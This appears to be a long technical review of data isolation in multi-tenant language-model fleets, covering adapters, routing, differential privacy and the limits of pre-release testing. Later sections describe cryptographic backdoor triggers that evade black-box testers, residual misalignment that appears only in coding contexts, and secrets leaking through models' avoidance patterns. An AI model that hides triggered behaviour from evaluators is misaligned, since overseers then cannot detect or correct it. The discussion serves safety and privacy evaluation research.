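UGI = mean over pairs (i, j) of |U(i's questions, i's adapter) − U(i's questions, j's adapter)|,

where U is a measure of quality such as accuracy.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested both metrics on five datasets with three to ten domains each. With one domain per user, an attack based on how well the model predicts each record had an average AUC of 0.97–1.00 on four of the datasets. The fifth dataset, PubMedQA, has ten domains that are clusters of medical articles from one source. The attack scored 0.81 on it with Llama and 0.95 with Mistral, but a stronger attack that also used the base model scored 1.00 with both. When the researchers replaced separate adapters with a prompt prefix such as "use domain 1", scores fell to 0.50–0.59, so the model was largely ignoring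 the prefix.

The UGI varied much more. It reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA but was close to zero on PubMedQA, where any domain's adapter did about equally well on any domain's questions. A low UGI can therefore occur without a leak when the domains are alike.

Scores can also be high when there are leaks. Suppose 1% of the law firm's records entered the hospital's training data by mistake, and the attack is otherwise perfect. The leaked records look just like the hospital's own, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.995. The UGI has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's adapter answers 60% of the hospital's questions and the law firm's adapter answers 10%, a gap of 0.50. If the law firm's adapter had learned some of the hospital's records and answered 15%, the gap would still be 0.45. Comparing the law firm's adapter with the base model on those questions would come closer to measuring leakage.

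Averaging hides even more, because one failed pair barely changes the mean. Ten domains make 90 ordered pairs, so if separation failed completely for one pair and was perfect for the rest, the mean AUC would still be 0.994. In a fleet of 1,000, one such pair would lower the mean by 0.0000005. The spread of the published scores suggests that some domains differed widely. With the detection threshold set to flag 1% of other domains' records wrongly, the prediction-based attack recognised an average of 81% of Llama's SimpleQA training records, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Since no score can exceed 100%, a mean and standard deviation that high imply that at least one score was below 50%. The adapter may simply have memorised less in that case, so the low score isn't evidence of a leak, but it shows that the mean is a poor guide to the worst pair.

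Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the DDI is only as good as the best available attack. They ran each training configuration once, and say their mechanisms have trouble scaling "beyond a handful of domains". That limit mainly affects users who need several domains at once, but the experiments did not include 1,000 separate customers either.

### What the shared part may learn

Non-interference fails if customers' data changes anything that other customers use. Providers have an incentive to share more than the base model, because adapters take up scarce memory on the processors that run it. A method called Compress then Serve, for example, extracts a common set of weights, V, from hundreds of finished adapters and stores only small differences for each customer. The answer then becomes

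y = Generate(W, V, δ_j, x), with V computed from D_1, …, D_N,

where δ_j is customer j's own part. Every customer's data can now influence every answer. That does not mean anyone could recover a record from V, but the provider would have to measure or bound the influence, because the design no longer excludes it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, object to such methods for this reason. They also criticise a method that keeps updating the shared weights as customers arrive, because each new customer's data silently changes the models of existing customers. In their design, SALT, the provider trains the shared weights on public data only and then freezes them. Each customer's private data changes only a very small adapter, usually of rank 1 or 2. V no longer depends on any private data, so the original argument applies again.

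SALT still saves memory under this restriction. On Mistral (7B), each customer's own part took 0.85 megabytes, compared with 13.6 megabytes for an ordinary adapter of rank 16. SALT also scored slightly higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (56.9% against 53.9%). With 512 adapters and limited bandwidth for loading them, the server handled 25% more requests per second. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and coding, and found that SALT could do worse than an ordinary adapter on tasks with an unusual format. Their claim of "strict data isolation" is based on the design, and their main experiments measure accuracy and speed, not leakage.

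In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) allow some mixing and measure the result. They want to restrict dangerous capabilities, such as expertise in virology, to authorised users. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to a network for each restricted subject before its main training. Text about virology always updates the virology module and sometimes also updates the shared core, with a probability of 50% in their experiment on an 800-million-parameter model. Switching off the module therefore does not undo everything the network learned from that text.

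Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a topic means that the model predicts text on that topic as well as a standard model did after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one switched-off topic, while a model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65. Ordinary language skills account for much of both scores. In this test, GRAM worked about as well as leaving the topic out of training, but this measurement does not prove non-interference.

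GRAM may also help as the number of combinations grows. One training run with four modules lets a provider switch on any of 16 subsets. Virology performance stayed about the same when all four modules were active, whereas summing four LoRA adapters worsened performance in every subject. In the story experiments, the separation held for up to 20 topics in a model of only 26 million parameters.

Separation also depends on knowing who each piece of data belongs to. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, the compute ratio on restricted subjects was 0.85 for both LoRA adapters and models trained on filtered data. Both methods treated unlabelled text as general text, so restricted material entered the shared part. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, perhaps because modules that had already specialised absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects.

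A provider's records of who owns each file correspond to these labels. Suppose each of 1,000 training runs has a 0.1% chance of including another customer's file by mistake. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 adapters are clean is 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, the provider would have to cut the error rate to about one run in 20,000.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* objects that restricted knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities, and Roland and colleagues raise the same objection. It is strong when a provider wants to remove something a model has already learned, but much weaker against a fleet built on a frozen base model that never saw any customer's records, because there is nothing to remove. The drawback of such a fleet is that each adapter is trained on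 less data, which lowers its accuracy.

### A router that loads the wrong adapter

The router has to decide which adapters a user may use, and sometimes also which of them suits the question. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) separated these decisions in *AdapterSwap*, an early design of this type. They trained one adapter for each of 21 websites and used a statistical model to match each query to the most similar website. Across four base models, the statistical model picked the right adapter only 69–81% of the time. That error rate would be far too high for access control, but AdapterSwap excludes restricted adapters before matching, so a wrong match makes the answer worse without exposing forbidden data.

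To test the restriction, Fleshman and colleagues gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 when the router could use every adapter, and between 15.2 and 68.0 when it could not use the document's own adapter, so the restricted adapter had been supplying most of the knowledge. But these figures are averages over many documents and don't limit what the model could reveal about any particular one. The design also makes deletion simpler, since removing a document means retraining only the adapter that learned from it.

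Even rare routing errors matter at scale. If a router loads the wrong adapter once in a million requests and the fleet handles ten million requests a day, about ten answers a day will come from another customer's configuration. Under the zero-failure rule, a tester needs about three million error-free requests to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. This is practical because the test only compares the customer's identifier with the adapter's, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. But the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test, and routing errors may cluster in unusual conditions, such as a server restart.

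A mathematical proof of the router's code could cover those conditions too, although Cittela's proofs, for example, do not rule out forged credentials. The guarantee is therefore absolute only if its assumptions hold, and a provider who tests those assumptions can again state only a level of confidence.

### Caches, logs and passwords

Customers with separate adapters still share the machinery that runs them, including caches of intermediate results. A cached result depends on the text and the adapter that produced it. If the server reuses it for another customer, the answer has an input that the formula for non-interference leaves out:

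y = Generate(W, θ_j, x, C), where the cache C may depend on every customer's data.

Even when the answer is correct, a difference in speed may reveal that another customer recently sent similar text. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents both kinds of leak, but means repeating some work. A provider can safely share cached results for text that it wrote itself and processed with the base model alone, since no customer's data went into them.

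Few published tests cover this layer. The 92% success rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for isolated departments combines two small experiments on a system with three tenants. In the first, guessed or leaked passwords opened tenants' databases in 2 of 35 attempts. In the second, 2 of 20 log entries exposed information they should not have contained. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bounds on the two failure rates are 17% and 28%. Even with no failures in all 55 trials, the upper bound on a single combined failure rate would have been 5.3%.

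Zhang and colleagues ran another 72 tests of whether data disappears at the end of a session. In 4 of 30 attempts, for example, the server failed to delete its cached copy. These tests measured leftover data, not whether another customer received it. They also report that no prompt extracted one tenant's secrets from another tenant's model, but they do not give the number of prompts, so that result gives no bound on how often such prompts could succeed.

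## The case for one privacy bound that covers all customers

Complete separation stops customers from learning anything from each other's data, and small customers lose the most. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who each want software to label family photos with names. None of them has enough photos to train an image classifier alone, but a group could train the general part of the classifier together, and each person would then need only a few pictures of each relative.

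A provider could train a shared component on every customer's data. The argument from construction then fails, because each customer's data can influence every answer. Differential privacy allows this influence but puts a mathematical limit on it. The limit is proved for the training algorithm, so it covers all 999,000 ordered pairs in a fleet of 1,000, including pairs that nobody tests. It also holds for every prompt, because a prompt only draws on a component that the provider has already trained.

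### What epsilon limits

Let M be the training algorithm, D the data of all customers, and D′ the same data with one customer's entire dataset replaced. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the level of customers if, for every such D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds during training. With a small ε, any result is almost as likely with one dataset as with the other.

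When δ is zero, the limit on correct guesses in a canary audit also applies to whole customers. An observer who considers D and D′ equally likely and sees the trained component can pick the right one with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

The δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. An algorithm that picked one of 1,000 customers at random and published all of that customer's data would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

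### One record or a whole customer

Many published guarantees protect a single record, so D and D′ differ in one document or one image. That may be enough for a patient who appears once in a hospital's files, but it does little to hide a law firm's habit of adding disclaimers, which shows in every document the firm owns.

An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is (kε, ke^(kε)δ)-private for k records, by a standard result called group privacy. If a customer has 1,000 records and each has a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the customer as a whole has a guarantee of only ε = 100.

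It is more efficient to limit each customer's total contribution directly. Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, describe a typical algorithm. In each round, every customer calculates how the shared weights should change to fit its own data, and shrinks this update if its length exceeds a limit C. The server averages the updates and adds noise. With N customers, replacing one customer's data moves the average by at most 2C/N in a round, so the noise needed to hide the change is proportional to

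C × √(T ln(1/δ)) / (Nε),

where T is the number of rounds. Ten times as many customers need a tenth of the noise. Each customer also trains some weights of its own, without noise, because nobody else sees them.

### Joint privacy and the billboard lemma

Those private weights create a problem for the definition, because the hospital's configuration is part of the system's output and has to depend on the hospital's data to be useful. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, illustrate this with a market that has plenty of two kinds of items. A good allocation gives nearly every buyer the kind they prefer, so anyone who sees the whole allocation can infer their preferences.

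Joint differential privacy, a definition from *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012), solves this by leaving each customer's own output out of the bound on that customer's data. For every customer i, the outputs that all the others receive, taken together, must satisfy the (ε, δ) bound when only i's data changes. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) applies the definition to aid programmes. A public list of recipients would reveal who is poor, so the programme tells each person privately whether they will receive aid.

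The usual way to achieve joint privacy is to publish a private shared component, as if on a billboard, and let each customer combine it with their own data. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Jointly Private Convex Programming*, state the result that justifies this, known as the billboard lemma. The proof takes four steps:

1. The provider trains a shared component V = M(D) with an (ε, δ)-private algorithm and gives it to everyone.
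2. Each customer j computes its own configuration, f_j(V, D_j), by any method and without noise.
3. Now change only the law firm's data. Every other customer still has the same data and the same method, so all their configurations together are a fixed function of V. Call it F(V).
4. Take any event E that concerns those configurations, and let S be the set of shared components that lead to it. Then P(F(M(D)) ∈ E) = P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ = e^ε × P(F(M(D′)) ∈ E) + δ.

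This is the definition of joint privacy for the law firm, and the same argument works for every other customer. If customers make random choices in step 2, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore on average.

### Strings, codes and habits

The practical meaning of ε depends on how likely the leaked item was to appear without the source's data. The table gives the maximum each ε permits when δ = 0. The third column is for a four-digit code in the law firm's data, which an assistant that had never seen it would guess once in 10,000 attempts. The last column is for a habit that would appear in 2.5% of answers even without the source's data.

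| ε | Observer identifies the right dataset | Assistant gives the law firm's code | Habit appears in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.011% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.027% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% | 99.97% |

To keep the habit from rising by more than one percentage point, ε would have to be 0.34 or less. At ε = 8, the theorem puts almost no limit on the increase.

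A guarantee of ε = 8 can still make leaks of long random strings unlikely. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a random 12-letter string in its data, as in the marker scan, and nobody else has a copy. A 2,000-character reply contains fewer than 2,000 such strings, so an assistant can produce at most 200,000 of the 95 quadrillion possible strings on 1% or more of prompts. If the law firm's data were not used, the chance that any of the other 999 assistants would produce the firm's string that often is about 2 in a billion. The guarantee multiplies this chance by at most 2,981, to about 6 in a million, and adds δ. If δ is one in a million, summing over all 1,000 customers gives a chance of at most about 0.7% that any customer's string appears in another customer's assistant's replies to 1% or more of prompts.

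Without running any tests, the provider would be more than 99% confident that no pair leaks its string at that rate. But this conclusion covers only exact copies of random strings, and it requires a privacy guarantee that covers each customer's data as a whole.

### One observer or all the others together

Each entry in a leakage matrix covers one target, but an attacker may see several. One company could open 50 accounts, and a stranger could talk to hundreds of public assistants. Together, these accounts or assistants might reveal enough to matter even if each reveals too little alone.

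Aliakbarpour and colleagues distinguish these threats. Their weaker definition, 1-out-of-t privacy, protects each of t customers from any single other customer. Joint privacy protects a customer even if all the others pool what they receive. A private billboard protects customers from anyone who reads the shared component.

They compare the definitions on a simple problem in which 1,000 customers have each answered the same 100,000 yes-or-no questions, and each wants to know the average answer to one question of their choice. Under 1-out-of-t privacy, the provider has to hide one customer's influence on a single average. Under joint privacy, it has to hide that influence across the other customers' 999 averages, which takes more noise. A billboard has to cover nearly all 100,000 questions because the provider can't tailor it to each customer.

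The next table shows the error that privacy adds for t customers and d questions. It also includes a related problem in which each customer wants a classifier. The figures in brackets use t = 1,000, d = 100,000 and ε = 1. They leave out constants and logarithms, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Protection against | Added squared error, averages | Added error rate, classifiers |
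|---|---|---|
| One other customer | 1/(ε²t²) (0.000001) | 1/(εt) (0.001) |
| All other customers together | 1/(ε²t) (0.001) | 1/(ε√t) (0.03) |
| Anyone who reads the billboard | d/(ε²t²) (0.1) | √d/(εt) (0.3) |

Without any privacy, the error would be about 0.001 for averages and 0.03 for classifiers. Protecting against a single observer therefore adds almost no error here, while protecting against a coalition roughly doubles it. A billboard multiplies the error by about 100 for averages and 10 for classifiers. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better under joint privacy or with a billboard, so better algorithms would not close these gaps. Most existing methods for joint privacy use a billboard, which makes privacy easy to prove but may make the results less accurate than they could be.

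The weaker definition can fail badly when customers collude. Under the conversion formula, noise that gives an ε of about 0.75 against one observer may give an ε of about 33 against 999 observers who combine their results, with δ at one in a million in both cases. A provider should promise protection from a single observer only if it can rule out collusion, which is hard when the assistants are open to the public.

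### What privacy costs in accuracy

Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, bound the cost for customers who each fit a linear model. The inputs have d dimensions, but only k directions matter, and the customers learn those directions together through a private billboard. With n customers and m records each, the average extra error is at most about

d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m,

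without logarithms and constants that describe the data. The first term is the cost of privacy. Doubling the number of customers cuts it to a quarter, and reducing ε from 8 to 1 multiplies it by 64. More records per customer don't reduce it at all.

With d = 4,096 and k = 16 (the width and rank of the adapter in the earlier example) and ε = 1, the privacy term is about 268 for 1,000 customers, which is too large for the bound to be useful. It falls to 0.01 only with about 164,000 customers. This suggests that a few thousand customers may be too few to hide each one without a large loss of accuracy. It doesn't prove that private training of a language model would fail, since the formula is an upper bound for linear regression with idealised inputs.

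A customer with plenty of data may do better learning alone. Bietti and colleagues simulated 1,000 users whose models had 95 of 100 parameters in common. With heavy privacy noise, learning alone overtook joint learning once each user had about 2,000 examples.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy*, found a similar pattern. They divided 10,000 images of handwritten digits among different numbers of owners and measured how often the resulting models recognised new digits. The private version used ε = 1:

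| Owners | Images per owner | Learning alone | Sharing without privacy | Sharing with joint privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 94.5% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| 64 | 156 | 92.1% | 94.0% | 76.5% |
| 128 | 78 | 86.4% | 93.8% | 81.7% |
| 256 | 39 | 76.8% | 92.0% | 78.4% |
| 512 | 20 | 72.4% | 93.3% | 74.2% |

Private sharing beat learning alone only with 256 or more owners, and then by about two percentage points. With 512 owners, the private result had a standard deviation of eight points between runs, so that advantage is uncertain. The guarantee also protected one image rather than all of an owner's images. For an owner with 39 images, group privacy gives ε = 39 and a δ far above 1, so the full set has no guarantee.

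For language models, the best evidence comes from Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They adapted Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise chat conversations, and scored the summaries by how many words each shared with a human-written one. The average score across four adaptation methods was 40.7 without privacy, 34.8 with ε = 8 and 16.7 with ε = 0.1.

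LoRA adapters reduced the model's prediction error on new conversations from 2.75 to 2.31 without a privacy guarantee and to 2.46 with ε = 8, which preserves about two thirds of the improvement. With ε = 0.1, the error was 2.76, slightly worse than with no adaptation. On German Wikipedia articles, there was no improvement even at ε = 8.

Marek and colleagues also attacked the adapted models. On the chat data, their strongest attack for telling training records from new ones had an average AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.97 without privacy, 0.78 with ε = 8 and 0.59 with ε = 0.1. This attack used a comparison model trained on similar data. An attack that had only the base model for comparison scored 0.51 at ε = 8. Attempts to extract planted strings were also close to chance at ε = 8, which fits the calculation for random strings above.

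They recommend strict settings, such as ε below 0.1, for sensitive data. But the chat adapters learned almost nothing at ε = 0.1, and the adapters' guarantees covered single records. Protecting whole customers at the same ε would generally need more noise, unless the fleet were large enough to compensate. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) reports progress by fine-tuning language models selectively, but describes the gap between earlier private methods and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

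### Must access control be absolute?

*Permissioned LLMs*, by Jayaraman and colleagues, sets a standard that would rule out all of these guarantees, because any ε above zero allows some influence. But a shared component can't meet that standard and still learn from customers. If ε and δ were both 0, replacing one customer's data with blank text would leave the probability of every possible component unchanged. Replacing the data of all 1,000 customers, one at a time, would also leave it unchanged, so the provider could have trained the component on blank text.

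Customers can have ε = 0 by training only on their own data, as Huang and colleagues point out. A provider must therefore either share nothing learned from customers or accept a positive ε. The first option still allows it to share weights trained on public data, as SALT does, and is the only option when a contract forbids any use of a customer's data for others.

The objection is hard to answer when ε is large. At ε = 8, the theorem does not rule out an observer identifying the right dataset almost every time, and few customers would accept that as access control. The reply is more convincing at ε = 1 or below, if the fleet is large enough for the component to remain useful. Even then, privacy noise can replace separation only in the shared component. An ordinary permission check can enforce exactly who can open a particular document, so a provider has no reason to accept a probabilistic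 limit there.

### Influence outside the bound

The theorem compares training with a customer's data to training without it, so the bound doesn't cover anything the base model had already learned. In most of the settings that Marek and colleagues tested, the adapted models reproduced more than 460 memorised passages from the original training data, even with strong privacy. If that data included a newspaper article about the hospital, the law firm's assistant may repeat it even if the hospital's own files had little influence on the shared component.

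Information that several customers hold gets weaker protection. The law firm may represent the hospital and have copies of its records. Hiding those records means hiding two customers' contributions, which doubles ε. Patterns common to hundreds of customers get almost no protection, and the shared component is meant to learn them.

The bound also assumes that the engineers added the noise correctly. A canary audit can show that the claimed ε is wrong, but passing the audit doesn't prove that the bound holds.

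Finally, private training doesn't limit what the system puts into a prompt. If a search tool gives the hospital's assistant one of the law firm's documents, the assistant can quote it in full, whatever the value of ε. The same is true if the router loads the law firm's adapter for the hospital, because the law firm trained that adapter on its own data without noise.

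## The case that testing before release cannot certify the worst case

Even a certificate that covers every pair of configurations depends on the prompts the tester drew. Sceptics of pre-release testing point out that a leak may need a particular prompt, such as one that names a patient known to both a hospital and a law firm using the model. Random test prompts will almost never contain that name, but the hospital's staff may type it every day, so a clean test of even a single pair is weak evidence against such a leak.

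### A leak on one prompt in a million

Suppose the hospital's assistant reveals the law firm's data whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger, and one test prompt in a million contains it. A 299-prompt test will find this leak about 0.03% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3 million prompts. The table shows how the cost grows for a fleet of 1,000 configurations:

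| Test prompts with the trigger | Prompts for one pair | Outputs, scanning each for every marker | Outputs, testing each pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 300 million | 300 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 3 billion | 3 trillion |

The marker scan would lose its advantage if each leak had its own trigger.

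A certificate from the 299-prompt test would still be true in this example, because the leakage rate over the test prompts is one in a million, far below the certified limit of 1%. But if 10% of the hospital's real prompts contain the trigger, one answer in ten will leak.

### What no tester can estimate

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that no statistical method can close this gap from outputs alone. The proof considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on prompts that contain a trigger. These prompts make up a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of prompts in real use. The tester must estimate the average harm in real use, but sees only outputs and has no access to real prompts. L is the difference in average harm between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. For leakage, L is 1 if the assistant leaks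 on every prompt with the trigger and on no others.

If the tester draws m random test prompts, the expected error of any estimate is, in the worse of the two cases (a safe model or one with the trigger), at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava's proof compares two assistants. Suppose one never leaks and the other leaks on 10% of real prompts. If ε is one in a million, there is a 99.97% chance that none of 299 test prompts contains the trigger. Both assistants then behave identically, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates of the leak rate. Any single estimate is at least five percentage points off for one of them. The formula gives a weaker minimum error of 2.5 points because the proof first turns the estimate into a yes-or-no decision, which loses a factor of two. With 3 million test prompts, the formula's minimum falls to about 0.12 points.

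Good testers don't draw prompts blindly, of course. They follow up on suspicious answers. Srivastava's second theorem covers these adaptive testers by using a trigger with no pattern. A random function assigns every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the prompts with numbers below ε set off the harmful behaviour. Earlier answers then give no clue about which prompt to try next, so m queries find the trigger with probability at most mε. The worst-case error is at least

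(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

This bound contains ε instead of the first bound's δ, because a random trigger is on average as rare in real use as in testing. With 299 queries and ε at one in a million, it proves only that the tester's error is at least about one in four million. Clever questioning cannot find a trigger without a pattern, but the theorem does not show that the tester would badly misjudge the risk in real use.

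Srivastava uses cryptography to build a trigger that is common in use but hidden from adaptive testers. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each prompt contains two strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. Someone with the key can work out a matching π for any x, so every prompt they send can set off the behaviour. A tester without the key has to guess, and with 128-bit strings each guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of succeeding.

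This result fails if the tester can compute f, because they could then pick any π, compute f(π), and send the matching pair. The result also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved.

### Whether ordinary leaks hide this well

An engineer could build such a lock only deliberately. The cryptographic theorem is therefore relevant to sabotage, such as a backdoor that a supplier hides in the base model, but has little relevance to unplanned leakage. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs construct worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave like them.

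The theorem about random sampling requires less than the adaptive theorem. Its first condition, a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, is easy to meet. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on few snowy roads before someone in a snowy region buys it. A shared memory that returns the law firm's notes only when someone asks about a common client would be similar. Unlike the trigger in the adaptive theorem, this one has a pattern, so a tester who writes prompts about each source's clients could find it much sooner than random sampling would.

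The second condition is that the model shows no trace of the problem on other prompts. This is less plausible for data learned in training. An adapter that has memorised the law firm's records may assign them a higher probability even when it doesn't reproduce them, and canary audits detect training data by looking for this difference. A retrieval error is more likely to meet the condition, because the model has no access to the document until the search tool returns it.

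The third condition is that the tester has no real prompts. If the provider can test with prompts from the hospital's logs, ε equals δ. A trigger in 10% of those prompts would then have a 95% chance of appearing within 29 draws. But a new customer has no logs, which is one reason providers also monitor their systems after release.

Ordinary training can produce triggers that nobody designed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had picked up harmful behaviour from earlier fine-tuning. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, a version of GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation. It still gave a substantial number when the system prompt was about coding, and in several other coding-related contexts. The experiment measured harmful behaviour rather than leakage between customers, but it shows that corrective training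 can leave a problem that appears only in certain contexts. This trigger was broad, so a tester who included a few coding prompts would probably have found it.

None of these theorems weakens a guarantee that comes from the system's design. A trigger cannot release data that never entered the computation, and the limit from differential privacy holds for every prompt. Srivastava therefore recommends combining tests with architectural constraints and guarantees from training.

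### Leakage that depends on the confidentiality instruction

A configuration's own instructions can change how much it leaks. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a random number in a model's context, told the model to keep it private, and sent it ordinary requests unrelated to the number. They trained a second model, the decoder, to guess the number's digits from the answers. All eight commercial models in the study refused every direct request for the number. But the decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

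According to the researchers, a model told to protect a number avoids writing it even where the number would be harmless, so its absence reveals it. In a further test, they put other numbers of the same length in the context without asking the model to protect them, and the decoder recovered those no more often than chance. GPT-5.4's stories in Holtzman and West's experiment revealed the secret word in the same way.

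Fairoze and colleagues then changed the wording of the confidentiality instruction without retraining the decoder. The table shows the share of digits it guessed correctly for two-digit secrets, where chance is 0.10:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard paragraph | One short line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
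| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's accuracy ranged from 0.054 with the short line to 0.643 with the long policy, so the sternest instruction made the secret easiest to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. These figures come from only ten held-out secrets and one random split of the data. The decoder was trained only on the standard paragraph, so a low score under another wording might partly reflect that mismatch. But Claude Opus 4.6 also avoided the secret much less under the casual wordings, which suggests that it did leak less.

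Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But when the secret was a single digit and the prompts came from a public collection of real chats, a decoder identified the digit from Claude Opus 4.6's answers 61% of the time, even after the researchers had removed every digit from the text.

The method also worked on personal facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote emails for a fictional user with a random subset of the user's stored memories in its context, and a decoder predicted which memories were present. The decoder's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a language model that looked for explicit mentions. From one email, the decoder detected that the user had read two books about adoption, although the email never mentioned them.

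A certificate covers only the prompts and instructions from which the tester sampled. A provider who tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the short instruction would have found no leakage above chance. But customers usually write their own system prompts, and that result would no longer apply if a customer replaced the instruction with a stern policy. In all these experiments the secret was already in the model's context, so the results don't measure how often one customer's data reaches another's configuration.

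### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Defenders of testing reply that a tester can learn about rare failures without waiting for one. A prompt that produces no leak in a single answer may still have a small probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

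They first estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare floods and storms, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n has a score of ψ or more, then

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

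Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak and the worst has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the chance of a leak, −ln p falls by a third between the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also reduces −ln p by a third, the tester can forecast, without having seen a leak, that the worst of 10,000 prompts will leak about once in 460 answers, the worst of 100,000 once in 60, and the worst of a million once in 15.

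In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles one model serving many customers. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then measured how likely each version was to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no system prompt in the test sample produced a probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14.

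The method avoids the need for millions of samples by assuming that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test already reaches the part of the tail where the pattern holds. A hidden trigger of Srivastava's kind violates the second assumption. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the scores are identical to those of a safe model, and the line fitted to them contains no information about the leak.

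*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts, for each prompt, a minimum number of answers before the first unsafe one, which could be a disclosure of private information. It then uses held-out prompts to adjust the predictions so that, for about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than predicted. This formal guarantee doesn't require the prediction model to be accurate, or repeated answers to the same prompt to be independent. But it holds only on average over new prompts from the same distribution, and a prompt that triggers a leak may be among the other 10%.

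### Sampling where failures are common

Another way to study rare events is to make them happen more often and correct for it afterwards. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with a steering vector that makes the model less safe. They draw answers x₁, …, x_k from the steered model and give each harmful one a weight. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, q(x) is the steered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

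(1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose the original model leaks once in 10,000 answers and the steered model once in ten, with the same mix of leaks. Each leak from the steered model then counts as a thousandth of a leak. A sample of 500 answers from the steered model will contain about 50 leaks, which gives an estimated leak rate for the original model of 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original model would probably contain none.

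Angell and colleagues found that these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 (8B) responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response.

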